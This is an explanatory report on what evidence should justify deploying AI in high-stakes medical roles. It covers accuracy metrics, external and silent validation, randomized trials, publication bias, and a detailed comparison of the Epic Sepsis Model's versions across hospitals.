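# What standard of evidence should license deploying AI in high-stakes roles

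## Kinds of evidence about an AI system, from test scores to trials

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read X-rays, warn hospital staff that a patient is getting worse and advise doctors on treatment. A wrong output in these roles can injure someone, so someone has to approve the system first, such as a hospital board member, a regulator or the head of the company that built it. That decision rests on a standard of evidence, written or unwritten, that sets which studies must exist and what they must have found before the system can be approved.

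Medicine has long had standards of evidence for drugs, and its studies of AI follow a rough order. Early studies are cheap and put no patient at risk, but they show only how well a system's output matches the right answers. Finding out what happens to patients requires later studies, which are slow and expensive. Much of the evidence comes from early studies. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to sort 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of clinical studies. About 38% of them tested a system on old records, and another 21% ran one on new patients without letting it influence care. Across the whole registry, 30.5% of the AI studies used a randomized design, and the median study enrolled 193 people. These shares are approximate because language models did the sorting. Researchers seldom have to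 register studies of old records, so the registry probably understates how much of the work stops at that stage.

### Fixed tests and old records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to score AI systems. It shows how a system compares with other systems, or with people, on those tasks only, and the result depends heavily on who picked them. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) tested an AI system and 26 radiologists, all of whom had recently passed a British qualifying examination, on ten mock versions of it built from 300 radiographs. With the pass mark at 90%, the radiologists passed four of the ten on average. The researchers attributed this to their radiographs, which they said were almost certainly harder than the real examination's. A benchmark also does not show whether its tasks resemble the job, where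 cases arrive unsorted and incomplete.

A retrospective evaluation is closer to the system's actual job. Researchers run the system on records that a hospital collected before anyone planned the test, and they compare its output with what the records show about each patient. The simplest version is internal validation, in which researchers build the system on part of the data and test it on the rest. This shows whether the system learned a pattern that holds beyond its training cases, but not whether the pattern has anything to do with the disease or exists in any other hospital.

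### What the accuracy figures mean

The results of such tests are usually a handful of numbers. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates such numbers on ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

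The most common figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93. A confidence interval allows for chance in which patients entered the sample. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Because of chance, a test with no errors also rules out only error rates above some level, which depends on the size of the test.

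AUROC depends on ranking alone. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would fall below any sensible cut-off for advanced surgery, and the AUROC would still be 0.91. To act on a score, clinicians need a threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, and left 316 unflagged, of whom 20 had cancer. Three more measures follow from these counts:

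- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are correct: 414 of 578, or 72%.

A clinician looking at an alert needs the PPV. Sensitivity and specificity start from the diagnosis, which nobody has yet. The PPV also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

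PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have the condition and get an alert. The denominator adds the share who get an alert without having the condition. When the condition is rare, nearly all patients don't have it, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had cancer, an unusually high share. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% of patients elsewhere had a malignant tumour. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, ADNEX's PPV, the share of its alerts that are correct, would drop from 72% to 48% at the specialist centres and to 23% at the others. Among 1,000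 women at those other centres, 95 would get a correct alert and 321 a false one. At a prevalence of 1%, the PPV would be below 3%. These figures are rough because sensitivity and specificity also shift between populations in practice. Low prevalence also reduces the PPV of hospital-ward alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Choosing the threshold is a value judgement. Setting it at 10% means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer, and the clinicians whom the ADNEX researchers consulted would accept thresholds from 5% to 40%. A measure called net benefit builds that judgement into the score by taking the share of patients whom the system flags correctly and subtracting the share whom it flags wrongly, weighted here by one ninth. ADNEX scores 0.44, while giving all 894 women advanced surgery without a model would score 0.43.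 Despite its AUROC of 0.91, ADNEX therefore adds very little net benefit among these patients at this threshold, though it would add more where cancer is less common or where surgeons weigh needless operations more heavily.

### New hospitals and new patients

A model can score well on held-back data by relying on cues other than the condition it is meant to detect. In their 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on radiographs with an AUROC of 0.78. When its evaluators compared fracture and non-fracture cases that were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the figure dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner's make and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled patients whom staff already suspected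 of having a fracture.

External validation, which tests a system on data from places or times not used to build it, is a partial check on this. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared published internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Of these, 81% did worse on the external data, and 24% lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the study features that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital reading such a paper has little basis for predicting how the system will perform on its own patients. The published results may also understate the typical drop, because developers can choose which external test to report.

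One successful test elsewhere is not enough either, since patients, equipment and measurement habits differ between hospitals and change over the years. Van Calster and colleagues go as far as to say that no prediction model is ever truly validated. They would be reassured by good and similar results from recent tests in tens of varied locations, but few systems have such results.

In a silent evaluation, the system runs live on new cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back data but 0.50 on live cases, where it flagged every kidney, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The main cause was that the training images were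 JPEG files and the live ones were PNG files. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more obstructions on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 to 0.92 on a second set of live cases. The fault harmed no patients because no clinician had seen the output.

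*Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, a 2018 plan for a silent study of heart-failure patients, acknowledges that the model's whole purpose is to change what doctors do, and that a silent study cannot measure this change because doctors never see the predictions.

### Live use

In early supervised use, the system's output starts to affect care, but on a small scale and with people watching closely. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares this stage to phases 1 and 2 of drug testing, which come before the large phase 3 trials. Researchers check that the system is safe in real conditions and study whether staff understand it, whether they follow it when it is wrong, and whether it slows them down. These studies may give a first sign that the system is useful,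 but they are usually too small to show that patients do better, and many have no comparison group.

A randomized controlled trial compares groups that use the system with groups that carry on without it. Researchers assign people, clinicians or sites at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Cluster randomization assigns whole groups together. A trial of a ward alarm might randomize wards rather than patients, because a nurse who learns something from the alarm at one bed will apply it at the next. In a variant called the stepped-wedge design, every site eventually gets the system, but in random order.

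Many trials aim to show that a system is good enough, for example when it would save staff time. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is one extra missed cancer per 1,000 people screened, the system passes only if the whole confidence interval for extra misses lies below one per 1,000. The margin deserves as much scrutiny as the result, because a wide margin lets a worse system pass.

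The choice of what to measure in a trial matters just as much. Researchers sometimes measure a surrogate outcome in place of the one that matters, such as polyps found instead of bowel cancers prevented. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, and sometimes there is no practical alternative. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) reviews software that identifies anatomy during gallbladder removal. The injury that surgeons most want to avoid, damage to the bile duct, is so rare that a trial would need many hospitals and long follow-up to detect a change in its rate. The review still rejects technical accuracy as a substitute.

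Even a large randomized trial covers only certain sites, a certain period and one version of the software, so monitoring after deployment has to detect what the trial missed, including rare harms and slow drift. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is an example of drift. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model's calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, had failed. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, because the model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Monitoring of this kind also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the system. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*,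 a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

### Accuracy, better decisions and better outcomes

People often confuse three claims about an AI system: that it is accurate, that people make better decisions with it, and that it improves outcomes. Tests on old records and silent evaluations can show that a system is accurate. They cannot show that people decide better with it, because even an accurate warning changes nothing if the doctor has already started treatment or has stopped reading the alerts. Better decisions also need not improve outcomes. For example, correctly detecting more small tumours on scans does not help patients if those tumours would never have grown.

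An accurate model can still cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and it treats only the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited from treatment now go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUROC after deployment is as good as before or better.

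Conversely, a model's AUROC can fall because the model has helped patients. Suppose doctors start giving a previously unused treatment to the patients a model marks as high-risk, and the treatment works. Those patients do better than predicted, which lowers the AUROC. Calibration is no more reliable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model's predictions match observed rates both before and after doctors start acting on them, then acting on them changed nobody's outcome.

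The proofs cover a simple setting, with one treatment, one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Simulations with ordinary treatment effects produced the same harmful pattern, but neither the simulations nor the proofs show how often it occurs in real hospitals. They do show that an accuracy figure, even one from live use, cannot by itself establish benefit.

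Requiring a randomized trial with patient outcomes for every system would be simple but expensive. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should judge AI by patient outcomes, but it acknowledges that trials are costly and recommends first learning as much as possible from silent evaluation and existing data. The gallbladder review proposes requiring stronger evidence the closer a system's output comes to an irreversible act. Under that rule, software that labels a stored video would need much less evidence than software that tells a surgeon where to cut.

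## How often results on past data hold up in prospective trials

The main reviews of medical AI trials report that roughly three quarters or more of the trials favoured the AI system. They do not report how often a good result on old records holds up in a prospective trial, which is planned in advance and follows new patients. Studies that follow individual systems from old data to new patients mostly find that accuracy falls. Both findings can be true because a trial usually tests whether care improves when staff have the system, and a system can lose accuracy and still help.

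### Counting the trials

Three reviews cover randomized trials of AI across all of medicine. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) covers 39 trials, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86, and *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covers 54. Their search dates and inclusion rules differ.

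| Review | Dates searched | Trials included | Trials favouring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | Any date to July 14, 2021 | Tools described as AI, compared with care without AI; conference abstracts and preprints allowed | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| Han and colleagues | January 1, 2018 to November 14, 2023 | Non-linear models built into patient care; full papers in peer-reviewed English-language journals | 70 of 86 (81%) |
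| Ceccarelli and colleagues | January 2015 to January 2026 | Systems that learn or adapt, used with actual patients in routine or near-routine care; full papers in English | 40 of 54 (74%) |

The similarity of these percentages is weaker confirmation than it seems. The two older reviews share several trials. The newest review has the latest search date, but it includes fewer trials than Han and colleagues found, and a different mix. Only six of its 54 trials tested polyp detection in colonoscopy, while Han and colleagues counted 37 trials in gastroenterology. Another 22 tested chatbots and similar programs that coach or monitor people. In 12 of the 54, the comparison group was on a waiting list or got nothing, which is easier to beat than ordinary care.

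Most of the trials were also small. The median trial in Han and colleagues' review analysed 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 trials took place at a single centre. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a later review, notes that only about a fifth of the 39 older trials had a low overall risk of bias. Positive results are less common than average in some specialties. In primary care, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found a positive main result in 11 of 19 trials (58%), though 19 trials are too few to estimate the share precisely.

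The 8,532 registered studies that Rokach sorted give a wider view because they include unfinished work. Rokach's keyword search ran to the end of April 2026, and about 35% of the studies enrolled fewer than 100 people. The share with a randomized design was about the same in 2025 (34%) as in 2018–2019 (about 33%), after a dip to 26% in 2021–2023. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) started from 43,394 English-language records dated January 2017 to April 2026 and kept 275, using filters that favoured prospective studies, deployments, economic evaluations and reviews. Even in that set, only 13 records contained a measure of workflow or process.

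Trials are rarer still in research on medical language models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for January 2023 to June 2026 and sorted the results with software. Of 11,628 records, 84 (0.7%) were randomized controlled trials. Only seven of the 678 records on agents, more autonomous systems that carry out several steps by themselves, had a randomized, controlled or prospective design.

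The trials also lag behind the technology. Among those that named a model, the median trial tested one released 21 months before the paper, so a doctor who wants randomized evidence about a current model will mostly find evidence about an old one. The lag came mostly from the choice of model, since 62% of the randomized trials tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found little evidence that the time trials take caused the lag. Among studies of model families still in development, randomized trials were no further behind than other studies. But only 22 randomized trials were in that group, so slow trials may account for some of the delay.

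### Why most published trials succeed

A positive trial usually means that care with the system beat care without it on one chosen measure. The system may still have performed worse than it did on old records. For example, a detector whose sensitivity fell from 95% to 88% could still catch cases that a doctor would have missed. In Han and colleagues' review, 58 of the 86 trials compared clinicians who had AI help with clinicians who did not, and only eight compared AI alone with clinicians. Of those eight, the AI did better in three, was non-inferior in three, showed no significant advantage in one and did significantly worse in one.

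This removes the contradiction, but a success rate of 81% is still high, and there are several possible reasons for it.

One possible explanation for the high success rate is that the trials measured outcomes that were easy to improve. In 46 of the 86 trials, the main measure was diagnostic yield or performance, such as the number of polyps found. By Han and colleagues' counts, these trials succeeded less often than the rest, in 35 of 46 cases (76%) against 35 of 40 (88%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if such surrogate outcomes inflated the success rate. The comparison is imperfect because many of the other 40 trials also used surrogates, such as the time a patient's blood sugar spent in the target range.

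Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, which separates measures of care from measures of health. Their search, which ran up to May 31, 2026, found nine studies in which clinicians treating adults on general medical services received live AI output. Six were randomized. Care processes improved consistently. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomized. In the only randomized trial with mortality as its main measure, the effect was concentrated in patients the algorithm had marked as high-risk.

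The largest randomized trial among the nine, by Yao and colleagues (2021), covered 22,641 patients and tested software that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart. Doctors with the software newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care. The diagnosis rate is a surrogate for better health and cannot show whether the extra patients diagnosed ended up healthier. The use of surrogates therefore explains why so many positive trials have produced so little evidence of better health, though it does less to explain why the trials were positive.

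Single-centre trials may also inflate the success rate, since a hospital that helped build a system may suit it unusually well. Of the 16 trials that failed on their main measure, Han and colleagues cite eight that improved on a secondary one, and six of these eight have the word "multicentre" in their titles. At most 32 of all 86 trials were multicentre. Even if the other ten failures were all in single-centre trials, multicentre trials would have succeeded no more often than single-centre ones, at about 81% each. If any of those ten were multicentre, the multicentre trials would have done worse. This is consistent with single-centre trials inflating the success rate, but the numbers are small, and a failed trial is probably easier to publish if it is large and multicentre.

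Unpublished failures could matter more. Han and colleagues cite a count by Pearce and colleagues (2023) of 627 AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, only nine of which had publications that were easy to find. Many of the rest were presumably still running, so we can't tell from this count how many failures went unpublished. But only 54 unpublished failures would be enough to lower the success rate to 50%.

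Selective publication probably affects results on past data too. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) plotted 451 published AUROC values and found almost none below 0.70. Differences in task difficulty could produce part of that pattern, as could the mathematical link between an AUROC and its margin of error. If weak results do go unpublished, the typical published result on past data is too high, and some of the drop in prospective trials is regression to the mean.

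The remaining explanation is that only promising systems reach a trial. Good scores on old data are unlikely to set these systems apart, because nearly every system has them. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched for studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared image-reading AI with doctors, and found 81 non-randomized studies, nine of them prospective. Researchers commented on how the AI compared in 77 of the abstracts and described it as not superior in only two. The same search turned up only ten randomized trials, eight of them unfinished.

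A trial needs an organization with the money and staff to run it, and few organizations have run many. Four groups (one university and three companies) ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials that Han and colleagues found. The 86 trials they found in total therefore represent certain well-funded products better than they represent medical AI as a whole. A hospital considering an algorithm with good retrospective results but no trial can't take the 81% as that algorithm's chance of success.

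### Measuring the drop in accuracy

To measure the loss of accuracy, researchers have to compare accuracy on old data with accuracy on new patients. Reviews often do this by comparing one group of studies with another. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The review searched seven databases up to May 29, 2025 for studies that checked such software against radiologists' readings, and included 29 studies of research algorithms and 16 of commercial products.

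Mean sensitivity fell by 0.066 for the research algorithms and 0.077 for the commercial ones between benchmark and real-world settings. The software would therefore miss another 66 or 77 of every 1,000 patients with a bleed, respectively. The commercial products' largest drop in sensitivity, 0.134, was for epidural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the skull and the outer lining of the brain.

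Some fall in sensitivity is plausible, but these figures are a poor guide to how large it is. Alhasan and colleagues list only three of the 16 commercial studies as prospective, so the "real-world" data are mostly stored scans from ordinary hospital work. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 0.43 to 1.00, so a gap of 0.07 could come from which studies fell into which group. Grouping the same studies differently removes the gap, with a pooled sensitivity of 0.899 for commercial products in clinical use and 0.890 for research algorithms.

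Results for a single product varied by more than the reported gap between retrospective and prospective results. Three of the studies tested software from the company Aidoc. Sensitivity was 0.89 and 0.87 in the two prospective studies and 0.68 in the retrospective one, the opposite of the pattern in the averages. The hospitals, patients and perhaps software versions differed, so this does not show that Aidoc's product works better in live use than on past data.

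The weakness of comparing groups of studies can be written as a sum. Call the systems that reached live use the tried systems:

(live accuracy of tried systems − past accuracy of all systems) = (live accuracy of tried systems − their own past accuracy) + (their own past accuracy − past accuracy of all systems)

The left side is the difference found by comparing the two groups. The first term on the right is the change that a hospital cares about, and the second is how much better the tried systems scored on old data than all systems did on average. Suppose all systems average 0.90 on old data, while those that reach hospitals averaged 0.95 there and 0.88 in live use. Comparing the groups shows a loss of 0.02, although the systems that reached hospitals lost 0.07. If those systems had scored below average on old data, the comparison would exaggerate the loss.

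Nagendran and colleagues describe an AI platform in China that diagnoses childhood cataracts and recommends surgery or follow-up. In a non-randomized test, its diagnoses were 98% accurate and its treatment recommendations 93% accurate. In a randomized trial with 350 children at eye clinics, the same platform's figures were 87% and 71%, while senior consultants reached 99% and 97%. The platform took 2.8 minutes, compared with 8.5 for the consultants, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it. This is the only trial in Han and colleagues' review in which AI did significantly worse than clinicians.

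The comparison also shows that performance fell by 22 percentage points on treatment advice and 11 on diagnosis, so a hospital could reasonably have considered the platform for an initial assessment but ruled it out for deciding on surgery. Following one system can also reveal why its performance dropped. The Toronto team, for example, traced its kidney model's failure on live cases to an image format.

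This method has problems too, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose than the old ones, or someone may have changed the software or its alert threshold in between. Systems that researchers pick for a very high first score will also tend to score lower the next time, because luck contributed to the first result. The best design would enrol every system that enters testing, fix its version and threshold, and define a correct answer the same way at each stage. Yu, Mohajer and Eng came close by comparing each of their 86 radiology algorithms with itself, but across datasets rather than trials.

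It can be hard to tell which language model a trial tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomized trials that named a model gave a version, access date or similar detail precise enough to identify it, compared with 83% of studies that compared models with one another. They suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the one being tested. This could keep a trial current, but researchers would have to record which model produced each result so that others could later check whether any one model's performance had held up.

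## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Outside researchers have tested two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, sometimes on the same patients, so its performance in live use can be compared with its developer's figures. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic records software to more than half of American hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to score the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff, who can start antibiotics and fluids sooner.

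### Version 1

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly. The model used logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a patient and adds them up. Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

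*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the patients with sepsis it flagged were already getting prompt antibiotics. Only 183 were not, about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

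Epic replied that a higher threshold, which produces fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

Later tests produced results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies covering 922,754 encounters and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The 11 individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the highest was below the low end of Epic's range. Two of the results came from the University of Michigan and the other nine from a single hospital network, so they are not fully independent.

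### Why Epic's figures were higher

In Malcom's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it.

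Version 1 made this worse by using antibiotic orders as predictors, since a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. A score that rises after the order can improve the AUROC without giving the doctor any new information. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested for this by keeping only the predictions made before treatment began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

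The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The choice of definition greatly affects measured accuracy. Cull and colleagues (2023) identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. The Michigan definition is still more useful for a hospital, because an alert can only help if it comes before staff have acted.

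Differences between hospitals also contributed. Across the nine networked hospitals, version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A developer's average from three health systems is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform at a cancer centre.

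### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2, released in 2022, uses a series of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

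Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had retrained version 2 and switched it on. The patients came from large specialist hospitals at Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six academic and community hospitals at Emory, and a MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland that serves many poor patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

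| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

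This time the outside results matched the developer's. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Three of the four sites scored within or above that range, and Michigan scored just below it. Version 2 also beat version 1 on the same patients at every site. Version 1, which ran silently, scored 0.65 to 0.84. Those scores also show how much better the old model could look under the Sepsis-3 definition. The comparison may favour version 2 somewhat. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it is then counted as having predicted. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

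No single threshold would work everywhere. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee more trustworthy alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, at 0.92, and a PPV of 20%. OHSU had a lower AUROC of 0.85 but a higher PPV of 26%, mainly because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

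The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues think that version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that began before the patient came to hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. A silent evaluation by Dutta and colleagues also suggests that measured performance depends on the mix of patients. It covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and found an overall AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3. But 68% of those encounters were emergency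 visits by people who then went home, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Including many patients who are obviously not septic raises the overall AUROC but doesn't help staff tell which sick patients have sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against two other official definitions of sepsis, and a vendor could honestly report the results under any of the three. The definition the US government uses to judge hospital quality gave a higher AUROC (0.94) than Sepsis-3 but a lower PPV (6.8%, compared with 11.4%), because it counted fewer than half as many cases. The definition designed for public health surveillance gave an AUROC of 0.85 and a PPV of 5.9%.

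It is less clear whether version 2 still depends on clinicians' suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, counting only predictions made before the first antibiotic or blood culture order did not lower the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition. Counting only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered it to 0.75. In the four-system study, counting only the time before staff had ordered any of these lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

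A sepsis model may be able to perform similarly at different sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 across four sites in another health system, based on 205,005 past encounters. All four sites were emergency departments, though, where Epic's model also performs best.

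### Counting patients or counting predictions

A patient who stays for five days gets nearly 500 scores, and researchers have to decide how to turn them into one result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did this in several ways with the same data. They ran version 2 silently, without local retraining, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The data covered 31,951 hospitalizations, 1,049 of them with sepsis.

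The usual method counts each hospitalization once. For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. Prevalence was 3.3%, or 3.28% before rounding. The formula for PPV then gives:

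PPV = (0.62 × 0.0328) / (0.62 × 0.0328 + 0.124 × 0.9672) = 0.0203 / (0.0203 + 0.1199) ≈ 14.5%

About 33 of every 1,000 hospitalizations involve sepsis. The model flags 20 of those and about 120 others, so it raises six false alerts for every true one. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98%.

Even this overstates how well the model performs. Suppose a patient develops sepsis on the fifth day, and the score was above the threshold at ten hourly checks on the first day and at two checks just before onset. A nurse would have seen all twelve alarms. Counted per patient, they become one success, and the ten early alarms are ignored because the evaluator knows when sepsis began and looks only at the hours before it. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with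 sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alarm.

Tuttle and colleagues calculated per-prediction results by testing the model every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The weighted average AUROC was 0.62, and the PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The PPV fell partly because prevalence was lower, since few patients develop sepsis in any given eight hours.

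Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alarms early, so muting after an early alarm can suppress a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their data. Both findings can be true, but a hospital that counts only the alerts it has removed will not notice the sepsis cases it now misses.

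The Tufts figure of 0.62 is unusually low. Scoring each prediction separately, Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight. Unlike Tufts, both had retrained the model locally. Tufts also skipped the first two hours and compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which is probably a harder test. However, the direction is the same in all three studies, and the PPV was very low whenever researchers counted each prediction over a few hours.

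The right count depends on what staff do with the score. The per-patient figures fit reasonably well if a nurse reviews a list of high-risk patients once a day, but the per-prediction figures fit better if the software interrupts a doctor each time the score is high. In the four-system study, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within four hours, but only four to eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. A larger share of alerts are correct with the longer window, but they are less useful for deciding what to do now.

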